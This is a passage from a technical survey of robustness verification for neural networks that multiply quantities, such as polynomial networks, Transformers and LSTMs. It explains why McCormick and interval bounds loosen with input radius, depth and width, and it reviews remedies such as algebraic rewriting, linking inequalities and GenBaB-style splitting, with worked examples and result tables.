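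| Degree 5, 30 units | 24.7 | 81.1 | 6 layers, 100 units | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| Degree 8, 70 units | 0.6 | 91.6 | 9 layers, 200 units | 73.5 | 91.1 |
| Degree 8, 24 units | 0.0 | 80.2 | 9 layers, 100 units | 62.0 | 82.0 |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute the failure to interval errors that accumulate from layer to layer and inflate c. The loss also grows with the number of inputs, because the added quadratic is lowest at the centre of the region, where it subtracts cε² for every pixel. For 784 pixels, that is 0.18c at ε = 0.015 and 71c at ε = 0.3, so when c is large the loss can exceed any realistic margin. Splitting one pixel at a time removes very little of this loss.

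Reducing the input size helped verification on STL10. For a degree-4 network on 96 × 96 images with ε = 1/255, 4.8% of images were proved robust, and the upper limit was 10.6%. Shrinking the images to 32 × 32 raised these figures to 17.9% and 18.0% but lowered accuracy from 35.1% to 31.8%.

These experiments don't include tuned McCormick planes. The closest comparison is DeepT's fast version, which is equivalent to an equal blend when the factors vary independently. Tuned planes with tight ranges for each partial product might do better than convexification at degree 8, where c is the weak point, but nobody appears to have published that test.

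### Later work

The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) still describes this verifier as the first for polynomial networks. It also notes that ReLU methods don't carry over easily because they depend on ReLU being piecewise linear. α,β-CROWN supports multiplication, so it can in principle handle the recursion directly.

Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, compute the exact Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary. Their networks use ordinary layers with a power t^d as the activation, instead of the recursion above. Setting the scores of two classes equal gives a polynomial equation for the boundary between them. The nearest point on the boundary satisfies a system of polynomial equations, which they solve with homotopy continuation. This method starts from a simpler system with known solutions and tracks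 each solution as the simpler system gradually changes into the original one. It finds all the isolated solutions, and the distance to the closest real one is the exact certified radius.

The cost depends on how many solutions there are, including complex ones. Alexandr and colleagues derive formulas for this number. For one hidden layer, with m the smaller of the input size and the number of hidden units, it is

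d(1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1))

With square activations, this count is only 2m. With cubic activations, it is 45 for m = 4 and about 3 × 10²³⁶ for m = 784. Depth also raises the count. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, the formula holds with m equal to the input size and d replaced by the total degree d^s, where s is the number of hidden layers. Narrow layers reduce the count. For example, a network with three inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and square activations has 36 solutions instead of 52.

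Most of these solutions are complex rather than real, so they are irrelevant to robustness. For random networks with one very wide hidden layer and a fixed input size, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the expected number of real solutions grows at most like the square root of the total number of solutions as the degree rises. Homotopy continuation still has to track the complex solutions, which limits the exact method to small networks or to squared activations with one hidden layer. Alexandr and colleagues also examined attention without softmax, whose scores are cubic polynomials in the input, and found fewer solutions than for a general cubic with the same number of inputs.

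## Why the bounds loosen as the input region and the layers grow

Certified radii for Transformers shrink with every added layer, and the polynomial verifier that proved most digits robust at degree 4 proved almost none at degree 8. Both methods rely on intervals, and bounds on products are unusually sensitive to interval width because the error of a McCormick plane is proportional to w_x w_y, the product of the two factors' interval widths. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the error.

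### A larger input radius

Suppose each input entry may change by at most ε, and let δ be the vector of changes. Before the first nonlinear operation, the two factors of a product are affine in the input:

x = x₀ + a·δ
y = y₀ + b·δ

where a and b are rows of weights. Concretizing a·δ gives a range of ±ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. The interval widths are therefore 2ε‖a‖₁ and 2ε‖b‖₁, and the error at the centre of the box is

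w_x w_y/4 = ε²‖a‖₁‖b‖₁

for L1, L2 and every blend of them. Doubling ε quadruples this error.

The error of a ReLU grows more slowly. If its input is v₀ + c·δ, the ReLU is exactly linear until r = ε‖c‖₁ exceeds |v₀|. After that, the chord's height above the ReLU at an input of zero is (r² − v₀²)/(2r), which is at most r/2. The table compares the two errors when v₀ = 0 and the absolute values of the weights in each of the three rows add up to 10.

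| ε | Product, error at the centre | ReLU, error of the chord at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 |

At small radii, most of the error in such a network comes from the ReLUs, and at large radii it comes from the products.

The certified radius shrinks more slowly than the error grows. If the certified margin is 1 − ε − Cε², where C measures the total error of the products, the largest certifiable radius is 0.62 for C = 1, 0.27 for C = 10 and 0.095 for C = 100. Once the quadratic term dominates, quadrupling C roughly halves the radius, and a hundredfold increase in C cuts it to about a tenth.

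### More layers

Deeper in the network, the factors' intervals come from earlier relaxations and are usually too wide. Suppose two factors have intervals centred on zero, and both are 10% too wide. Their product's interval is then 21% too wide, since 1.1² = 1.21, whereas a ReLU applied to either factor would leave the excess at 10%. If each later layer multiplies two products from the layer before, the excess is 46% after the second layer of multiplication, and after the fifth the intervals are 21 times as wide as they should be.

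The excess width compounds less when the factors stay far from zero. If both factors are close to 10 and their intervals have small widths w_x and w_y, the product's interval has a width of about 10(w_x + w_y), so if both input intervals are 10% too wide, the product's interval is also about 10% too wide.

Each layer also adds new errors. Take two inputs with x² + y² ≤ 1 and a network in which every layer computes

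x′ = x² − y²
y′ = 2xy

Since x′² + y′² = (x² + y²)², no value in this network ever leaves [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic, with the exact rule for squares, gives:

| Layer | Interval for x | Interval for y |
|---|---|---|
| Input | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| 2 | [−4, 1] | [−4, 4] |
| 3 | [−16, 16] | [−32, 32] |
| 4 | [−1,024, 256] | [−1,024, 1,024] |

Linear bounds are no tighter here for any choice of mixing weights. At the input (0, 0), the linear bounds on every quantity lie at or outside the ends of these intervals, so their worst values over the whole region do too.

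The first error arises because the box [−1, 1] by [−1, 1] includes the point where x and y both take their largest values, which cannot occur together. Later layers square that error and add their own. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) studies a similar problem called the wrapping effect, a term from research on dynamical systems. It proves that interval bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers even when the layers preserve all distances and the true range does not grow. For example, a layer that rotates two coordinates by 45 degrees widens their intervals by a factor of about 1.41. After 20 such layers the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as at the start, but no point from the original square ever has a coordinate above 1.42.

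A backward pass avoids the problem in this example because it substitutes affine layers exactly. But bounding a product requires an interval for each factor, and the box formed by these intervals discards the relation between the factors. The wrapping effect therefore recurs wherever the network multiplies two variables.

Wider layers loosen the bounds further. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares true ranges with interval bounds in networks that have random weights and no activations. With two layers, the ratio of the true width to the interval width is proportional to one over the square root of the middle layer's size. At 500 units the ratio is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. With six layers of at least 500 units, the ratio is at most 0.056³, so the intervals are at least 5,700 times too wide. Networks with trained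 weights can behave differently.

The linear bounds that Shi and colleagues computed for Transformers in 2020 loosen much more slowly with depth. The table gives the average certified radius as a percentage of the distance to the closest word that changes the prediction, for three ways of measuring the change to a word's embedding.

| Measure of the change | Yelp, 1 / 2 / 3 layers | SST, 1 / 2 / 3 layers |
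|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 13 / 3 / 2 | 30 / 24 / 13 |
| Euclidean length | 48 / 14 / 7 | 69 / 50 / 29 |
| Largest single change | 27 / 8 / 3 | 32 / 23 / 13 |

The percentage falls with depth in every row. Part of the drop may occur because deeper models really are more fragile, since the closest word gives only an upper limit on the safe radius. Comparing rows is harder because swapping a word usually changes every coordinate of its embedding, while the smallest harmful change in the first row may involve only a few coordinates.

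### More inputs

The sum ‖a‖₁ tends to grow with the number of inputs n, even if the Euclidean length of a stays the same. If a has length 1 and all its entries have equal magnitude, each entry is ±1/√n and ‖a‖₁ = √n. For two such factors, the error at the centre of the box is nε².

Part of this growth occurs because the output itself can change more. If every entry may change by up to ε, the whole input can move a Euclidean distance of ε√n. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of δ, then a·δ can't exceed ε‖a‖₂, where ‖a‖₂ is the length of a. The error at the centre is then ε²‖a‖₂‖b‖₂, which is ε² here for any number of inputs.

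This advantage disappears if the verifier later replaces the ball with a box. The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners ρ√n from its center. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting bounds can also be up to √n times looser. For a layer of 1,024 units, that is a factor of up to 32.

Chiu and colleagues tested a ReLU network with about 65,000 neurons that classifies small colour photos, limiting the Euclidean length of the change to the input. α-CROWN proved 2.5% of the images robust, while multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers proved 47.5%. When they recomputed the constant terms of α-CROWN's linear bounds for the Euclidean ball instead of the box around it, α-CROWN proved 63.5%. This network has no products of two varying factors, but sums of such products can lose precision in the same way.

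Suppose the 2d factors in the dot product x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d have a combined Euclidean length of at most ε. Since 2x_m y_m ≤ x_m² + y_m², the dot product is at most ε²/2. But each factor can reach ε on its own, so the planes bound each term over the box [−ε, ε] × [−ε, ε], and their error at its centre is ε². The tightest upper bound they can give on the dot product is therefore dε², which is 128 times the true maximum when d = 64.

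### More hidden units

If the intervals stay the same, doubling the number of terms in a sum doubles the error at the centre. Attention divides each score by √d, where d is the number of terms, so the error grows only in proportion to √d. Going from 64 to 512 terms multiplies the error by 8 before the division and by about 2.8 after it.

Adding separate bounds for each term loosens the total only if the terms cannot all reach their worst values together. Consider a layer of 256 bilinear units, each of which multiplies two weighted sums of the same 64 inputs. Each input ranges over [−ε, ε], the weights are random values of ±1/8, and the margin adds or subtracts each unit's output. Both factors of a unit then range over [−8ε, 8ε], so the McCormick planes have an error of 64ε² at the centre. Over all the units, the planes can't certify a lower bound on the margin above −16,384ε².

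The true minimum is much closer to zero. A random weight matrix of this shape and scale stretches a vector by a factor of at most about 3, and δ has a length of at most 8ε. The vector of first factors and the vector of second factors therefore each have a length of at most about 24ε. The sum of their products, with any signs, is at most about 576ε² in absolute value. The bound is at least 28 times too loose because an input change that makes one unit's product large makes many of the others small.

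### What one plane per side costs

If all the factors in a dot product vary independently, relaxing it one term at a time is as tight as relaxing it as a whole, because its convex envelope is the sum of the envelopes of its terms. A function and its convex envelope have the same minimum over a box, even after adding the same linear function to both, so the best weighted average of each term's two lower McCormick planes gives the exact minimum.

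A fixed plane can still give a much looser bound than necessary. For a sum of 64 products with every factor in [−1, 1], using L1 for each product gives a lower bound of −192, while an equal blend of the two lower planes gives the true minimum of −64.

### What shared inputs cost

Tuning cannot recover the loss that arises when factors depend on the same inputs. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ range over [−1, 1], and consider

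(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂)
x₁(x₂ + x₃) − x₁x₂

The first expression equals x₁² − x₂² and the second equals x₁x₃, so both have a minimum of −1.

| Method | (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) | x₁(x₂ + x₃) − x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| L1, with U1 for the subtracted product | −8 | −7 |
| Interval arithmetic | −4 | −3 |
| Best blend of planes | −4 | −3 |
| True minimum | −1 | −1 |

In the first expression, both factors range over [−2, 2]. L1 is −4x₁ − 4 and L2 is 4x₁ − 4, so the equal blend is the constant −4. No blend gives a tighter bound, because both planes equal −4 at x₁ = 0. The product never reaches −4, because one factor would have to be 2 and the other −2. The first factor is 2 only when x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the second is 0. As in the toy classifier, the reachable pairs form a diamond that contains no corner of the box.

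The same thing happens with ordinary weight matrices. Suppose two rows of weights have entries of ±1/√n and agree in sign on half of the inputs. Let A be the contribution of those inputs to the first factor and D the contribution of the rest. The first factor is A + D and the second is A − D, so their product is A² − D². The true minimum is −nε²/4, but the best planes give −nε², which is four times too low for any number of inputs n.

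In the second expression, the planes bound each product exactly because its factors are independent. The loss comes from adding the products, since the planes allow x₁(x₂ + x₃) to be −2 and x₁x₂ to be 1 at the same time. The first value requires x₂ and x₃ to have the opposite sign to x₁, which makes x₁x₂ equal to −1. Rewriting either expression before bounding it removes the loss.

In attention, the two factors of a product can depend on the same inputs. Suppose only one token of a 32-token sentence may change. In the first attention layer, 63 of the 1,024 scores involve that token. In 62 of them, one factor is constant, so the McCormick planes are exact. The remaining score multiplies the token's query by its own key, and both depend on the same inputs. From the second layer on, every token's representation depends on the changed token, so both factors of every score do too.

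The attention weights also depend on each other because they add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have weights a and 1 − a and the same value V in [−1, 1]. The head then outputs V for any a, so if the rest of the margin subtracts V, the true result is 0. But when a can range over [0, 1], the best planes for aV and (1 − a)V give a lower bound of −1. *Convexification of Bilinear Terms over Network Polytopes* reports that McCormick's planes often give poor bounds on products in which one group of factors has a similar limit on its sum.

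### How far term-by-term relaxation can fall behind

Researchers in global optimization have proved limits on this kind of loss for sums of products of two variables, with fixed coefficients and each variable in [0, 1]. At any point, the McCormick gap is the distance between the upper and lower bounds obtained from all four planes for every product. The convex hull gap is the distance there between the best possible concave upper bound and convex lower bound on the whole sum. The ratio of the two gaps measures how much is lost by relaxing each product separately.

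The ratio depends on which variables multiply each other. Draw a point for every variable and a line between any two that appear in the same product. Luedtke and colleagues proved in 2012 that if all coefficients are positive, the ratio is always below 2. The exact limit depends on χ, the smallest number of colours that lets every line join points of different colours. For even χ, it is

2 − 2/χ

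and for odd χ, χ + 1 takes the place of χ. With two colours the ratio is 1, so the planes are as tight as possible. A set of queries multiplied by a set of keys needs only two colours.

If the coefficients have mixed signs, the guarantee is much weaker. Luedtke and colleagues proved only that the ratio is at most the number of variables. Even two colours no longer ensure tightness. Their example has four variables:

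x₁x₃ − x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₄

When every variable is 1/2, the McCormick gap is 2 and the convex hull gap is 1. The expression can be read as a sum of four attention scores for two queries, x₁ and x₂, and two keys, x₃ and x₄, with one negative coefficient. Ataei's attention score has the same form, and there the planes gave a bound of at least 4 when the true maximum was 2.

*Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, Dey and colleagues, 2015) shows that relaxing term by term loses nothing, at any point of the box, if and only if every closed loop of lines has an even number of positive coefficients and an even number of negative ones. The loop in the example has three positive coefficients and one negative one, so relaxing term by term is loose somewhere in the box. A plain dot product has no loops, and neither does a weighted sum of the scores between one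 query and several keys, so for these the planes are as tight as possible whatever the signs, provided the variables are independent. Loops appear once the margin involves two queries and two keys.

Luedtke and colleagues also asked whether a single constant limits the ratio for any number of variables when the coefficients have mixed signs, and Boland and colleagues showed that none does. They took all possible pairs of n variables and gave each product a coefficient of 1 or −1 at random. The ratio at the centre of the box is then at least √n/4 with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows.

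The proof compares the McCormick gap with the convex hull gap at the centre. Each product adds 1/2 to the McCormick gap whatever its sign, for a total of n(n − 1)/4. For the convex hull gap, each way of dividing the variables into two groups gives a sum, which is the total of the coefficients of the products with one variable in each group. The gap is half the difference between the largest and smallest of these sums. Random signs mostly cancel, so no sum is likely to exceed 0.6n^1.5 in size, and neither is the gap. For n = 1,000, the McCormick gap is 249,750 and the convex hull gap is almost certainly below 19,000, which makes the McCormick gap at least 13 times as large.

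This ratio also applies to certified bounds. If the variables range over [−1, 1] instead, the function has the same value at any point and its mirror image through zero, so its minimum and maximum equal the two envelopes' values at the centre. Even with perfectly tuned planes, the certified range is therefore at least √n/4 times as wide as the true range.

Boland and colleagues also proved that the ratio never exceeds 600√n, so the worst-case ratio grows on the order of √n. This limit is less useful in practice because, with such a large constant, it is lower than the earlier limit of n only for functions with more than 360,000 variables.

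Typical ratios are smaller. Luedtke and colleagues generated 4,000 random functions of seven variables and found the largest ratio for each. With positive coefficients, the ratios reached the theoretical limit of 1.75. With mixed signs, the largest was 3, although their theorem allows 7. The ratio was larger for functions that included more of the possible products of two variables. With mixed signs, it averaged 1.5 for functions with 30% to 40% of these products and 2.3 for functions with more than 90%. They also proved that adding a product to a function never reduces the difference between the two gaps.

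## What to do when a product's bound is too loose

A negative lower bound can mean that the property is false, that the bound on a product is loose, or that the bound on some other operation is loose. The compute needed for the remedies varies by several orders of magnitude, so it helps to find out which case applies before trying any of them.

### Find the operation at fault

An attack searches for an input with a low margin, usually by gradient descent inside the allowed region. The true minimum margin lies between the certified bound and the lowest margin the attack finds. If the attack finds a negative margin, the property is false and tighter bounds cannot prove it. Otherwise, the gap between the certified bound and the attack's lowest margin is the most that tighter bounds could gain.

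At ε = 0.7, just beyond the radius where the linear method stops working, both factors in the toy classifier lie in [0.6, 3.4], and the backward pass gives m ≥ 0.7s + 0.5t − 0.86. This lower bound equals −0.5 at s = t = 0.3, where the true margin is 0.2.

The verifier can trace the missing 0.7 exactly by running the network once at the worst input and recording each operation's loss. This loss is the gap between the operation and the line or plane that replaces it, multiplied by the absolute value of the operation's coefficient. At any input, the losses add up to the true margin minus the linear bound. Here x is at the lower end of its interval, where L1 is exact, so the product loses nothing and a better plane for it would not improve the bound. The ReLU's upper line gives 0.7 where the ReLU gives 0, which accounts for the whole loss. Splitting the ReLU at zero gives a bound of 0.2 in both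 halves and proves the property.

In the diagonal example, x = 2 + t, y = 1 + 3t, t lies in [−1, 1] and the margin is xy − 10x + 20. An attack finds a margin of 1.25 at t = 0.5, while the best blend of planes gives a lower bound of −1. The product is the only nonlinear operation, so its linear relaxation causes the entire gap of 2.25.

A large loss at a product can come from earlier relaxations, which may have widened the intervals that the product's planes depend on. One way to test this is to replace the two factors' intervals with the ranges they take over a few thousand sampled inputs and recompute the margin. The new margin is not a sound bound, but if it is barely better than the old one, tighter sound intervals will not help much either.

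Troxell and colleagues propose measures that describe a whole verification problem instead of one operation. One is the lowest sampled margin minus the interval bound, divided by the absolute value of that margin. For the toy classifier at ε = 0.5, the lowest sampled margin is 1 and the interval bound is −1, so the measure is (1 + 1)/1 = 2. It exceeded 200,000 on 16 of 90 problems with fully connected digit classifiers. They took this as a sign that loose intervals were the main obstacle.

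Another measure estimates how many inputs the margin depends on. It adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, squares that sum, and divides by the sum of the squared entries. The result is about 1 if a single input matters and about n if n inputs matter equally. When it is small, splitting a few inputs may settle the problem quickly. In one group of image classifiers, at most two of five verifiers could solve each of seven problems, and the measure was above 1,000 for all seven.

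### Tighten the factors' ranges

The error of a product's planes is proportional to w_x w_y, so narrowing both intervals by 10% removes 19% of it. Once the diagnosis has identified one product, the verifier can give its two factors their own mixing weights and a few more gradient steps. Doing this for every product in the network would take too much memory.

Using known facts about a factor to tighten its range can take even less compute. Suppose attention has two tokens whose scores both lie in [−1, 1]. Applying interval arithmetic to the exponentials, their sum and the quotient puts the first softmax weight in [0.07, 3.69]. But a softmax weight is smallest when its own score is lowest and the other scores are highest, and largest in the opposite case. Evaluating these two cases gives [0.12, 0.88]. If the weight multiplies a value in [−1, 1], the tighter range reduces the error at the centre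 of the box from 1.81 to 0.38 and takes a few extra exponentials to compute.

In the diagonal example, the intervals of x and y are already exact, so this remedy gains nothing there.

### Rewrite the algebra

When the same input appears in both factors or in several products, expanding the expression may remove the repetition. The two examples from the discussion of shared inputs both recover their true minimum:

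| Expression, inputs in [−1, 1] | Best planes | Rewritten as | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) | −4 | x₁² − x₂² | −1 |
| x₁(x₂ + x₃) − x₁x₂ | −3 | x₁x₃ | −1 |

In the first row, the tangent at zero gives x₁² ≥ 0 and the chord gives x₂² ≤ 1. The second row leaves a single product of independent factors, and the equal blend of L1 and L2 is exact for that product.

Attention weights that add up to 1 allow a similar step. With two tokens, the head's output aV₁ + (1 − a)V₂ equals V₂ + a(V₁ − V₂), which has one product instead of two. If the two values are always equal, V₁ − V₂ cancels to zero in a backward pass and the product disappears. In this case, the planes for the original form were too loose by 1 when V ranged over [−1, 1].

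Expanding an expression can also loosen its bound. The square (x₁ + x₂)² is never negative, and a verifier with a rule for squares directly gets a lower bound of 0. If the square is first expanded into x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², the lower bound drops to −2, because the verifier computes the planes for x₁x₂ without using the x₁² and x₂² terms.

One identity applies to every product:

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)²

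It replaces the product with two squares of single quantities. For a lower bound, the verifier puts a tangent under the first square and a chord over the second. In the diagonal example, (x + y)/2 is 1.5 + 2t and (x − y)/2 is 0.5 − t, which lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. The chord gives

−((x − y)/2)² ≥ t − 1.25

and the tangent to the first square at 2.25 gives

((x + y)/2)² ≥ 9t + 1.6875

The margin also contains −10t, so the slopes cancel and the bound is 0.4375. This proves the property without a split, whereas the best blend of planes gave a bound of −1.

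The chord's largest error is the squared width of the interval of x − y, divided by 16. If x and y vary independently, that width is w_x + w_y, and (w_x + w_y)²/16 is never smaller than the envelope's largest error, w_x w_y/4. The identity therefore helps when x and y rise and fall together, so that x − y varies much less than it could if they were independent. In the example, x − y has a width of 4, so the chord's largest error is 1, compared with 3 for the envelope.

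Rescaling the factors can improve the result further. Multiplying x by √3 and dividing y by √3 leaves the product unchanged and gives both factors the same slope in t. Their difference is then constant, so the bound reaches the true minimum of 1.25. For an upper bound, the tangent and the chord swap places, and the identity helps if x + y varies little. Either bound requires an extra backward pass for x + y and another for x − y.

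A rewritten expression may also round differently from the one that the deployed network computes.

### Bound a composite product jointly

If a factor is itself a nonlinear function, bounding the factor first and the product afterwards loses the connection between them. Consider the margin s²y − 2s − 5y + 7 with s in [1, 3] and y in [0, 1]. Its minimum is 1, at (1, 1) and at (3, 0). The usual route names the square f, finds that f lies in [1, 9], and uses the planes

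fy ≥ y
fy ≥ f + 9y − 9

Even a linear program that keeps both planes and every tangent to s² gives only 0.5, at s = 2 and y = 0.625.

The missing information is how f depends on s. The tangent u = 2s − 1 never exceeds f, and it never exceeds 5 on the interval. Since y is not negative,

fy ≥ uy = 5y − (5 − u)y ≥ 5y − (5 − u)

where the last step uses y ≤ 1. Substituting u gives s²y ≥ 2s + 5y − 6, so the margin is at least 1, which is exact.

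For y in [l_y, u_y] and any lower bound u on f that never exceeds a number a, the same steps give

fy ≥ (u_y − l_y)u + l_y f + ay − a u_y

The number a works like an extra endpoint inside f's interval. He and Tawarmalani derived this inequality and several others for optimization solvers that introduce a new variable for each intermediate quantity. *Improved convex and concave relaxations of composite bilinear forms* (Wilhelm and Stuber, 2023) shows how to use these inequalities as functions of the original inputs, without the new variables. This form suits bound propagation, which already computes a linear lower bound on each factor to find the factor's interval. It only needs to compute one more quantity, the largest value of that linear bound.

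Wilhelm and Stuber propose three ways to bound the factors. The one based on subgradients, the slopes of linear functions that touch a convex function from below, made their solver faster on a library of optimization problems. They did not test any of the three on neural networks.

Anyone who implements their rules should derive them again first, because two terms in the upper bounds of the accepted manuscript contain the second factor where the derivation gives the first. For example, when both factors lie in [1, 3] and each has the constant 1 as its lower bound, the last printed upper bound is 1 at the point (3, 1), where the product is 3.

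The joint planes for LSTM gates also bound a composite product directly. The conic relaxation for attention and αBB for polynomials bound many products together, but they require much more computation.

### Link the factors with linear inequalities

The McCormick envelope is the tightest convex region over a full box, so it can improve only if the verifier rules out part of the box. In the toy classifier at ε = 0.5, x − y equals 2t − 2 and x + y equals 2s + 2. Two extra backward passes therefore give

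−1 ≤ x − y ≤ 1
3 ≤ x + y ≤ 5

These inequalities describe exactly the diamond of reachable pairs.

SCIP, a solver for global optimization, uses such inequalities in two ways. The first is to narrow the range of the product. In SCIP's source file *nlhdlr_bilinear.c*, Mueller lists the points where the product can reach its extremes when up to four inequalities cut the box: the corners of the box, the points where an inequality's line meets an edge of the box or another line, and the point on each line where xy switches between rising and falling. There are at most 22, and the solver discards those that violate an inequality. For the diamond, the remaining points give products of 2, 2.25, 6 and 6.25, so the range is [2, 6.25], while the four corners of the box give [1, 9]. If xy is a factor in another product, the narrower range reduces that product's error by almost half.

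The second use is to build better planes. Both lower planes are exact at the corners (l_x, u_y) and (u_x, l_y), so a lower plane can rise only if an inequality cuts off at least one of them. Lines that slope upward, such as x − y = 1, do this, and lines that slope downward help the upper planes in the same way. With x − y between −1 and 1, the difference-of-squares identity gives

xy ≥ 2x + 2y − 4.25

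At the centre of the diamond this equals 3.75, the best possible value, while L1 and L2 give 3.

The four-corner test no longer applies to such a plane. At (1, 3), the plane gives 3.75, above the product of 3, but the inequalities exclude that point. A correct test has to check the corners of the reduced region and the point on each slanted edge where xy minus the plane is smallest.

When tightening bounds, SCIP skips products with a factor whose interval is narrower than 0.1, and it keeps a new plane only if the plane removes more than 5% of the remaining error at the solver's current point. A neural network verifier could apply the same tests, measuring the error at its current worst input.

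Inequalities can also link the outputs of several nonlinear operations. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute such inequalities for only two or three units at a time. They rank the units with a score adapted from GenBaB's rule for choosing splits, then use linear programs to tighten the intervals throughout the network. For comparison, they ran a version that covers nearly all units in groups.

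One test network combines ReLU, bilinear and softmax layers. The verifier Marabou had almost four hours to answer each of 36 robustness questions about it.

| Bounds at the start of the search | Questions settled | Average time for those settled, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit separately | 10 | 46 |
| Linked, for selected units | 29 | 54 |
| Linked, for nearly all units | 36 | 6,485 |

The averages cover different sets of questions because the first method settled only 10. The tests used small digit classifiers and, as far as their description shows, a single image at four input radii. Even so, a few links accounted for most of the gain and took little extra time.

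### Split an interval

Splitting helps even when every other remedy fails, because the planes' error shrinks with the intervals. The verifier cuts one factor's interval in two, bounds the margin on each part, and keeps the lower of the two bounds. Halving w_x halves the error w_x w_y/4. On the box [1, 3] by [−2, 4], the error at the centre is 3. Cutting x at 2 or y at 1 leaves an error of 1.5 at the centre of each piece.

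If both factors depend on the same input, cutting that input's range narrows both of their ranges at once. For x = y = t with t in [−1, 1], the best planes give a lower bound of −1, but the true minimum of xy is 0. After a cut at t = 0, L2 is the constant 0 on the left half and L1 is the constant 0 on the right half, so the lower bound is 0, which is exact.

This requires the verifier to update both intervals. If it narrows x to [0, 1] but leaves y at [−1, 1], the planes become −t and 2t − 1, and the best blend gives only −1/3. The same effect appears in the diagonal example:

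| Action | Lower bound on xy − 10x + 20 | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| No split | −1 | 1 |
| Cut x at 2, keep y's interval | 0 | 2 |
| Cut x at 2, recompute y's interval | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cut the upper piece again, at x = 2.5 | 1.25 | 3 |
| True minimum | 1.25 | |

The verifier must also use the cut as a constraint. On the lower piece, where x ≤ 2, the better plane gives m ≥ 2 − 3t. Its worst case over the whole input region, at t = 1, is −1, as if there had been no split. But x − 2 is never positive on this piece, so adding β(x − 2) to the right-hand side is sound for any β ≥ 0. Here x − 2 = t, so β = 3 cancels the slope and gives a lower bound of 2. Verifiers tune β by gradient steps, as they do the mixing weights. This is unnecessary when the cut is on a network input, because the input region itself shrinks.

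Splitting takes more computation as the number of pieces grows. Splitting each of 20 products once produces up to 2²⁰ pieces, or about a million, so choosing what to split matters more than computing each bound quickly.

### How GenBaB chooses a split

GenBaB, the splitting framework of Shi and colleagues, can split the interval of any input to a nonlinear operation. It starts with tuned bounds for the whole problem and splits only if they don't prove the property. It repeatedly takes an unproved piece, splits one interval, bounds both halves, and discards any half whose margin it proves positive. The proof is complete when no pieces remain. A graphics processor handles many pieces in parallel.

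To pick the quantity, GenBaB estimates the bound that each possible cut would give:

1. During the first pass, store a lower and an upper linear function of the network's input for every quantity that could be cut.
2. For a candidate x and a cutting point p, set x's interval first to [l_x, p] and then to [p, u_x], and rebuild the bounds of the operations that x feeds.
3. Propagate the stored coefficients back through those operations only. This gives an inequality of the form m ≥ Ax + c.
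4. Replace x with its stored lower or upper function, depending on the sign of A, and concretize.

The shortcut in the last step avoids a full backward pass for each candidate. An older rule for ReLU networks drops the term Ax instead. On a network with sine activations, replacing that rule with the new one raised the number of proofs from 9 to 56 out of 100.

The estimate determines which factor of a product to cut. Volume can't, because cutting either factor in the middle halves the volume between the planes. The estimate also counts everything else that depends on a factor. In a sentence of 32 tokens, one coordinate of a query multiplies the matching coordinate of 32 keys, so cutting that query coordinate once tightens 32 products.

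Before verification starts, GenBaB chooses the cutting points and stores them in a table. For each pair of interval ends, it looks for the point that minimizes the total volume between the upper and lower bounds of the two halves. For two-input operations, it tries intervals within [−5, 5] in steps of 0.1. The table takes up 800 megabytes. Building it took about 12 minutes for an LSTM or a vision Transformer, and each network needs this only once.

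For a product alone, the answer is always the middle. Cutting x at p leaves a volume of

w_y²((p − l_x)² + (u_x − p)²)/2

which is smallest halfway. A table can do better only when the quantity also feeds something else, as an LSTM's cell state feeds both a product and a tanh. The middle can be a poor choice even so. If x = y = t and t lies in [−1, 3], cutting at the midpoint, t = 1, gives a lower bound of −1, while cutting at 0 gives the exact minimum of 0.

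GenBaB also saves time by not recomputing other intervals after a cut. As a result, it gets the weaker result in the second row of the table above when x and y are separate quantities that depend on the same input.

### What splitting achieved

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on LSTMs and vision Transformers with a limit of 300 seconds per case. For the networks they trained on colour photos, they removed the cases that plain linear bounds could prove and those in which an attack found a counterexample, leaving only hard cases. The table gives the number of cases proved. The specialized verifier is PROVER for LSTMs and DeepT for Transformers, and the last column counts the cases in which the attack failed.

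| Network | Specialized verifier | Tuned bounds, no splits | Splits on ReLUs only | All splits | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | no ReLUs | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, photos, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, photos, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
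| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

On the Transformers, splitting added 220 proofs, 213 of them from splitting ReLUs alone. The other seven came from also allowing splits at the remaining nonlinear operations, which include products, division, squares, square roots and exponentials. A likely reason is that splitting a ReLU once makes it exact on both sides, whereas splitting one factor of a product only halves the error. The input radius was also small, 1/255 per pixel value, and at small radii ReLUs tend to lose more precision than products do.

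Splitting added only two to five proofs per network on the LSTMs, which contain no ReLUs. On the two photo LSTMs, at least 80 of 100 cases remained open. Most of the improvement over PROVER came from tuning the bounds.

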